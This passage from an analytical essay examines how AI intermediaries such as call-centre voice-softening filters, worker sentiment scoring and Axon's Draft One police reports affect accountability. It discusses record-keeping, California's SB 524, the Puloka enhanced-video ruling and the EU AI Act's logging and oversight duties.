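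The operator's best protection is therefore to have the filter controlled by someone who is penalized when faults are missed. If the head of department's bonus fell whenever his team missed a fault, he would want the operator to know which callers were angry.

### What say workers have

The Korean union survey that Lee reports suggests that employers rarely give operators much say over such tools. More detailed evidence from Britain concerns software that scores calls rather than altering them. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) draws on a November 2025 survey of more than 700 call-centre workers and interviews with union representatives from eight call centres. Among agents in telecoms and finance, 81.3% had their voices recorded constantly. Such recording typically includes sentiment analysis, in which software estimates the emotional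 tone of a conversation. Supervisors used to judge agents by listening to a sample of their calls, but software can now analyse every call.

This too is uncertainty absorption, but here the worker is the source and the receiver is her manager, who gets a score in place of the calls. Some workers said their scores had dropped without explanation since the software arrived. Managers and outside developers typically assured them that it analysed only the technical content of a conversation. Many of the representatives doubted this, and many suspected that it was sensitive to accents and could put neurodiverse staff at a disadvantage. Many managers seemed to have only a limited understanding of how the algorithms worked. The employer could set pay by the scores without being able to explain them, so it had the power to use the software but not to inspect it.

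Union representatives say that measures related to sentiment can change the variable part of an operator's pay by up to 40%. Although this is not her whole wage, the change would matter a great deal to a low-paid operator. If she sounds more pleasant when a voice filter makes callers sound calmer, she has a financial reason not to switch it off, even on a call where she would rather hear the real voice.

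Some of the call centres let workers ask a manager to review a bad score, but in others a review was hard to get. Workers felt less negative about the software where they could challenge scores more easily and a manager could correct mistakes. This doesn't show that reviews made the scores more accurate, and employers who allow challenges may also treat their staff better in other ways, which could explain the difference. The representatives were concerned about more than accuracy, since employers often consulted them only after deciding to adopt the software, when little was left to settle about pay or discipline.

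An Italian agreement shows what unions can get with a stronger legal position. Partnership on AI's *How an Italian trade union won AI protections for call center workers* describes Italy's first company-level agreement on AI, which the outsourcing company Konecta Italia signed with the communications union SLC-CGIL in March 2025. Italian law already required employers to negotiate over new technology, which gave the union leverage, whereas Britain has no legislation specific to AI. The union won safeguards against surveillance and a role in governing the tools, but found it harder to protect its members against job losses and some uses of their data. This account comes from the union's senior representatives. A similar role in governance would at least let operators ask what a filter removes before the company buys it.

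Employers might benefit from this as well. An interview published by McMaster University's DeGroote School of Business mentions survey evidence that customers get better service when workers have autonomy and don't fear punishment, though well-run companies may simply have both. The interview also argues that unions help expose problems with technology. This argument is more convincing, because operators are likely to be the first to notice when a filter garbles a voice, and they will report it only if they expect someone to listen.

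### Should receivers control their own filters?

One proposal is to give control to the worker who has to listen, and there are good reasons for it. She suffers the abuse and knows what she can bear on a given day. Workers' needs also differ in ways an employer can't easily foresee, and no single setting would suit both a worker who finds high voices painful and one who dreads low ones.

She doesn't bear all the consequences of what she filters out. Softening every angry voice with her knowledge is worthwhile overall only if sparing her one angry caller is worth more than 1.13 escalations. Suppose it is worth 0.2 escalations to her. The filter then gives her a benefit of 0.06 per call, and the company and its customers lose 0.34. If none of that loss falls on her, she will sensibly switch the filter on. Her employer can make the opposite mistake. If sparing her an angry caller is worth 2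 escalations, the filter brings a benefit of 0.60 per call, but a manager who never hears the shouting may leave it off to avoid the 0.34 loss.

A toggle that she clicks during a call avoids much of this problem. She hears the caller shout before she clicks, so she already knows he is angry and can escalate his call. Her loss stays at 0.66, and the filter spares her all but the first few seconds of shouting. She may still miss a later change, such as anger turning into panic. If she leaves the filter on all the time, she misses the first shout too. Whether receiver control harms callers may therefore depend more on whether the filter is off when each call starts than on who controls it.

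The clicks would also make a useful record. An employer with a legal duty to deal with customer harassment could count them as incidents. But an employer that already scores every call might count them against a worker as a sign that she can't cope. She would then stop clicking, and the company would lose both the protection and the record. A union agreement could bar the employer from counting clicks against workers.

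The case for receiver control is much weaker when the receiver is powerful. A low-paid operator has a strong claim to protection from abuse, but a director who sets his AI assistant to leave hostile letters out of his weekly summary has no comparable claim, because hearing about serious complaints is part of his job. The same goes for a safety inspector who asks for a summary of confirmed faults only. Her report is shorter, but it leaves out residents who suspect a gas leak and can't prove it. These receivers may prefer not to hear about a problem because they would then have to deal with it.

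Even an operator who controls what she hears doesn't have to control what the company can know. She could choose the volume, the pitch and the moment when softening begins, while a mark she can't remove still shows her that the caller is angry. With a reliable mark, her loss is 0.66 whatever she chooses to hear, so making the call more comfortable for herself no longer harms the caller. The unaltered recording could go to someone whom neither she nor the head of department manages, since both have a reason to want some calls forgotten. This arrangement would help a content moderator much less, because a mark can show that a comment contains a slur but often can't show how bad it is without repeating it.

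## Whether anyone can still be held to account

When the refund customer's lawyer writes to the company, someone will have to decide who was at fault. The company may discipline the operator, and a court may ask the company to explain how it handled the call. Neither the company nor the court can judge fairly without knowing what the operator heard.

### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the political scientist Mark Bovens, gives a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office or even a journalist.

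Bovens includes consequences in accountability because the possibility of facing them distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. The consequences don't have to be formal. An ombudsman, for example, often can't punish anyone but can still get people redress. Transparency alone isn't accountability, because a company can publish a great deal that no particular forum examines.

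The actor held to account for a voice filter has to be a person or organisation that built, bought, configured or relied on it, because the filter can't justify what it did and a fine would have no effect on it.

Suppose the operator tells her manager that the refund customer did not sound upset, and the manager plays a recording of the customer shouting and gives her a formal warning. Bovens's conditions are all met, because the operator explained herself, the manager questioned her, and consequences followed, yet the manager punished her for ignoring something she never heard.

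### The argument

The worry about AI intermediaries and accountability can be set out in four steps:

1. A forum can judge conduct fairly only on what it can learn about that conduct.
2. Whether a worker acted reasonably depends on what she could have known, and an intermediary changes what she perceives.
3. Unless someone keeps the original signal, the delivered signal and the filter's settings, the forum can't tell what she could have known.
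4. The forum will therefore blame the wrong person or nobody.

The call-centre example shows how this could happen. Operators who don't know that the software softens every angry voice miss all 20 severe faults in 100 calls, and 14 of those 20 customers were shouting. What an investigator concludes depends on which recordings the company kept:

| Recordings kept | How the 20 missed faults look |
|---|---|
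| Original voices only | 14 look like negligence, 6 like bad luck |
| Softened voices only | All 20 look like bad luck |
| Both | The filter explains 14, and 6 were bad luck |

Keeping only the originals makes operators look negligent in 14 cases, although each operator responded sensibly to what she heard. SoftVoice's call recording could also make an operator look negligent if it keeps only the customer's real voice. Keeping only the softened audio protects the operators from blame, but also whoever chose the filter.

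However, a forum can sometimes impose consequences without knowing what anyone perceived. If the company owes the customer £90, it owes him the money no matter how he sounded, and some laws make a company liable for harm whether or not it was careless. So the customer may well get his refund, but a court that orders it hasn't decided whether the operator deserved her warning or whether the company should change the filter.

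A worker may still get the information they need despite an intermediary's changes. Suppose software makes callers sound calmer, and a caller says he smells gas. An operator who logs the call as routine can't blame the software, because it didn't change the caller's words. Even a recording of the altered audio would prove that the caller mentioned gas. Without any recording, a careless operator could use the software as an excuse.

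A forum may also need fewer records than the argument assumes. The softened audio alone shows what the operator heard. If the company has only the original, it may be able to reproduce the softened audio using the same software version and settings. But it can't recover the original from the softened audio.

The argument also leaves out a record the forum does need, the one showing what the company told the operator. Logging the refund call was reasonable if she didn't know that the software softened every angry voice, but a mistake if she did, because she should then have escalated every call. The recordings would be the same either way, so the manager would have to check training records or written notices.

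### Moral crumple zones

The fourth step assumes that a forum without good evidence will blame someone close at hand. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives a reason to expect this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is the person nearest to an automated system, who absorbs the blame when it fails even though she had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation.

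One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where the operators had too many alarms and lacked a vital measurement. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The automated system had information about the water level in the steam generator tank, but the control room had no direct indicator of it. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted.

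Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found systemic problems and recommended better control-room design. Yet near the start of its report, it said the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor if not for human failures.

The Three Mile Island operators did make the accident worse, as Elish accepts, but their mistake was reasonable given what their instruments showed, much as the call-centre operator's was reasonable given the voice in her headset. The accident is also a reason not to rely too much on records, because investigators could establish what the instruments had shown and much of the blame still went to the operators. Later accounts could at least use that evidence to correct the story. If a call centre kept only the original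 recordings, its operator would have no record of what she heard.

### People filter bad news too

Companies lost information between the shop floor and the boardroom long before they had AI. In a 1962 study, William Read compared 52 managers' actual problems with what they told their superiors about them. The more a manager wanted promotion, the less accurately he reported his problems, especially if he didn't trust his superior. In 1970 Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser showed experimentally that people are more reluctant to pass on bad news than good, even when they aren't responsible for it. They called this the MUM effect. When Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a 2003 paper, 85% recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise a concern with their bosses.

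After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

An operator might therefore have played down the customer's anger even if she had heard it, perhaps because her manager dislikes escalations. A fair comparison for the filter is an ordinary workplace, where some anger never reaches the manager.

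A manager has ways of dealing with operators who filter what they report, however. She can ask them what they left out, or talk to several operators, who are unlikely to all omit the same thing. Operators also know they may be found out and punished. But if every operator has the same voice filter, they will all tell the manager that customers sound calm, and their agreement will make the false impression more convincing.

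Software has the advantage that a company can test it. An engineer can run the same recording through a filter again, change one setting and measure the difference, whereas nobody can replay a conversation to find out what an employee would have said if she had been less afraid of her boss. If a filter keeps complete records, it could be easier to hold someone accountable for its distortions than for those of a chain of nervous managers. Without those records, the company loses this advantage and can't investigate how the filter distorted the information.

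### Police reports and the missing draft

The longest-running dispute over such records concerns police reports in the United States. Axon, a maker of police body cameras, sells Draft One, which uses a language model to turn the audio from an officer's camera into a draft report. The officer edits the draft and signs a statement that it accurately represents what she remembers. Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a police report is often the only official record of an incident and that it affects decisions about detention and plea bargains.

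The officer was there, so the software doesn't alter what she perceived at the time. It alters the account that prosecutors, judges and defence lawyers receive, but the draft may also alter the officer's memory. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later they read an AI-generated report of it, and some of them received a version with errors, which significantly impaired their memory of the incident. Watching the camera footage or actively checking the report for mistakes largely prevented this. An officer who was present should remember more than someone who read a summary, so the effect on her may be smaller. Still, her signature is weaker evidence if the draft has influenced the memory she checks it against.

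Until late 2025, Axon's Draft One did not save its drafts. Once an officer copied the text into a report and closed the window, the AI's version disappeared. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, investigated the product in 2025 and found that an Axon product manager had said this was "by design". He said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

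Axon also made a more principled argument, in a statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*. A spokesperson said that Draft One mirrored existing practice, in which only the final, approved report is saved and available to the defence. No one expects an officer with a word processor to keep every version. EFF replied, convincingly, that a word processor's drafts all have one author, whereas Draft One's report has two. If a report written by one officer contains a false sentence, it is clear who wrote it. If the software wrote the first version and that version wasn't saved, an officer could blame the AI for a lie, or be suspected of lying after merely missing the AI's mistake.

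Some police departments couldn't identify which of their reports involved AI. The department in Lafayette, Indiana, told the Electronic Frontier Foundation that it had no way to list them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because each carried a disclosure that staff could search for. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, refused to accept any AI-assisted police narratives.

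Supervisor review doesn't solve the problem. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2026) asked 92 people with long experience of approving police reports to assess 80 reports, without knowing which ones officers had drafted with AI. They rated the AI-assisted reports as significantly less accurate (*p* = 0.038), although overall quality ratings did not differ reliably. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), the difference in accuracy would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th. Yet reviewers approved both kinds equally often, about 22% of the time, and did no better than chance at guessing which reports involved AI. If the people who sign off on a report can't tell whether software helped to write it, a defence lawyer who sees only the finished text probably can't either.

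### What California's law keeps

California responded with SB 524, which the governor signed in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The state's public defenders proposed the law, according to the California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025). Police chiefs and a police officers' association opposed it, according to the California Assembly's *SB 524*.

Under section 13663 of the California Penal Code, police who write a report wholly or partly with AI must disclose this in the report and name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the official report, together with a record of who used the AI and which footage it processed. A draft does not count as the officer's statement under the law, so a defence lawyer can't attribute the AI's words to the officer.

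Axon has since changed the product. Its *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes an option to retain the original AI draft, which police administrators can download. The option is off by default and available only in the United States. Axon also logs changes to the retention setting, so an auditor could find out who turned it off.

The saved draft can't always show whether the officer or the software introduced an error. Suppose a man only reached towards his waistband, but the final report reads "into". If the AI's draft used "towards", the officer made the change. If it used "into", the word may have come from the software or from the officer, because Draft One lets officers type or dictate extra details before it writes anything. Axon doesn't save those details, and its audit trail shows only that the officer provided some. The camera's audio can settle the question only if somebody described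 the movement aloud.

As first introduced, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025) would have required agencies to keep every draft, but the final law requires them to keep only the first. An officer can reject a draft and generate another, so the first draft may not be the one she worked from. Even if agencies kept every draft, the record would be incomplete if nobody kept her notes.

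Axon offers other safeguards, but they help a court less. A department can have the software insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, which the officer must delete before submitting the report. It can also require the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words. An officer could delete the absurd sentences, move a few phrases around and still leave "into" unchanged. By default, a newly created user role can read transcripts and generate drafts but can't play the footage, even though Spearing and colleagues' results suggest that watching it is one of the things that would help most.

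Most states have no such law. Policing Insight reports that California was only the second state, after Utah, to require police to disclose AI drafting. SmarterArticles cites an August 2026 Cowboy State Daily article saying that three Wyoming police departments are testing AI for writing reports or reviewing evidence, and that no state law specifically requires them to keep the original draft or disclose the use of AI.

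### An enhanced video in court

In *Washington v. Puloka*, the court had the original footage, which made its decision much easier. Joshua Puloka faced three murder charges over a shooting outside a bar in 2021, and argued self-defence. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on a phone. The footage was blurred, so an expert hired by the defence sharpened it with an AI program made by Topaz Labs, which advises against using its technology for forensic work.

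According to Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*, the state's expert said that the tool had added about sixteen times as many pixels and changed shapes and colours. The software had therefore generated more than nine in ten pixels in the enhanced version. An AI enhancer learns from other videos what sharp images tend to look like and fills in plausible detail. In Blackwell's terms, it can't add information about this shooting that was not already in the ten seconds of footage. The best argument for allowing it is that it might help a juror notice something that is hard to see in the original. But a juror couldn't tell what the phone recorded from what the software added.

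On 29 March 2024, the judge excluded the enhanced version. Washington's courts use the *Frye* test, under which a new scientific technique must be generally accepted by experts in the field. The judge wrote that the tool used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* notes that the unaltered phone video was already in evidence, so the jury could still watch it.

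The jury convicted Puloka in May 2024, and Kent Reporter's *SeaTac man sentenced to life in 2021 Des Moines triple murder* says that he was sentenced to life without parole the following month. The trial court's ruling on the AI-enhanced video doesn't bind other courts, but it has remained a reference point. Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels*, from December 2025, calls it the first major ruling on such evidence and quotes guidance that judges should ask whether an AI application is "authentic, relevant, reliable, and material".

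A court could not handle a softened phone call the same way if the company had kept only the softened audio. Excluding that audio would leave the court with no recording of the call, and admitting it would give the false impression that the customer was calm.

### Does the EU's AI Act reach a voice filter?

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed attempt so far to legally require records and human oversight of AI. Whether it covers a voice filter depends mainly on whether the filter counts as an emotion recognition system, which the Act defines as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data such as the voice. Under the Act's introductory text, detecting a raised voice doesn't count unless the system uses it to infer an emotion.

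A filter that flattens every caller's pitch would therefore fall outside the definition, but software that classifies a caller as angry and then softens his voice probably falls within it. The vendor could object that the software's purpose is to change the sound and that judging the caller's mood is only a means. A court might accept this, but that would be odd, since the software can't pick out angry callers without making the inference that the Act regulates.

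Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned most systems that infer the emotions of workers or students, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover customers. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a call centre may track its customers' anger, for example to help staff cope with it, but not its employees' emotions.

If the filter does count as emotion recognition, three sets of duties matter here:

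| Duty | Who benefits | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people exposed to the system that it is operating | The caller | 2 August 2026 |
| Record events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months | Investigators and regulators | 2 December 2027 |
| Let trained people understand, override and stop the system | The overseer, and perhaps the operator | 2 December 2027 |

The last two belong to the rules for high-risk systems, which were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year.

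The notice to callers tells a customer that software is analysing his emotions, but not that the operator hears a calmer voice. If he knew that, he could say in words how urgent the matter is. The duty to give notice also does little for the operator, because the system infers the caller's emotions, not hers. She has a better claim under another of the high-risk rules, which requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system. That rule is currently due to apply from December 2027.

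The Act's logging duty is also narrow. It requires logs that make a system's operation traceable, and a list of times when the filter switched on might be enough. It doesn't specifically require a call centre to keep the caller's original voice alongside the softened one. Keeping logs for six months would have been long enough for the refund customer, whose lawyer wrote after one month, but many legal claims arrive later.

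The rules on oversight don't fit a voice filter well. They require the people overseeing a system to be able to interpret its output correctly and to be aware that people tend to rely on it too much. An operator who hears only the softened voice can't interpret it correctly, however well her employer trains her. To comply, a company would probably need to give her a mark or meter that indicates the softening, or a way to hear the original.

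### Records that would settle the refund call

The remedies discussed most often let a forum establish different things:

| Record | What it would show about the refund call | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Original and softened audio, aligned in time | How the customer sounded and what the operator heard | Who chose to soften his voice |
| Log of settings, software versions and changes | Who controlled the filter that day, and whether she could switch it off | How the customer sounded |
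| Mark on the altered call | That the software changed this call | What it changed, unless the mark says |
| Independent sample of original calls | How often the software softens angry voices | What happened on this call |

The pair of recordings is the most useful, because it prevents both of the mistaken judgements in the earlier example. It also needs little storage. Ten minutes of ordinary telephone audio takes up about 5 megabytes, so a second copy of 1,000 ten-minute calls would need around 5 gigabytes.

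The settings log matters most when the company, rather than the operator, has to explain itself. If the head of department turned up the softening a week before his bonus was due, the recordings would show only that voices became calmer, but the log would show that he made the change. AI agents need the same kind of record, since a trace may not show who gave the agent permission to act or when that permission changed.

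A mark is worth keeping when a company can't store the original. With one, the manager would at least have known that the customer's voice might not be what the operator heard, and that she should ask before issuing a warning. A mark that the operator saw during the call could also count against her. If her screen showed "caller angry" and she logged the call anyway, she can't claim she had no way to know. This is fair as long as the company also records whether the mark appeared.

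Sampling can show where the burden of proof should lie, even though it can't establish what happened on one call. Suppose an auditor finds that the software softens half of all angry voices, and records from before it was installed show that operators mistakenly logged 10% of angry callers as routine. Out of 30 angry callers, the software now softens 15, and the operators log all of them as routine. They also mistakenly log 1.5 of the other 15 as routine. If the auditor knows only that an angry caller was logged as routine, there is a 91% chance (15/16.5) that the operator heard a calm voice. A manager with no recording of what the operator heard should therefore assume that the filter was responsible. The manager would wrongly excuse about one operator in 11, which seems much better than wrongly punishing the other ten.

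The auditor has to choose the calls and get the originals without going through the department that sets the filter. If the head of department chooses them, he can leave out the week when he increased the softening. The auditor also needs the power to make someone answer for the sample, because without that, in Bovens's terms, it provides transparency but not accountability.

One drawback of keeping recordings is that they contain customers' personal details and sometimes an operator's worst moments at work. A court can also order the company to hand them over, and Axon's product manager was candid about how its customers feel about that. A reasonable compromise would be to delete most pairs after a few months and keep those linked to a complaint, a cancelled contract or a disciplinary case until it is resolved.

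Companies will still be tempted to save fewer records than they should, because a missing record usually helps whoever controlled it. An employment agreement could change this by barring a company from disciplining an operator over a caller's tone unless it can produce the audio she heard. The operator who took the refund customer's call would then keep a clean disciplinary record, and the company would have a reason to save the softened audio as well as the original.
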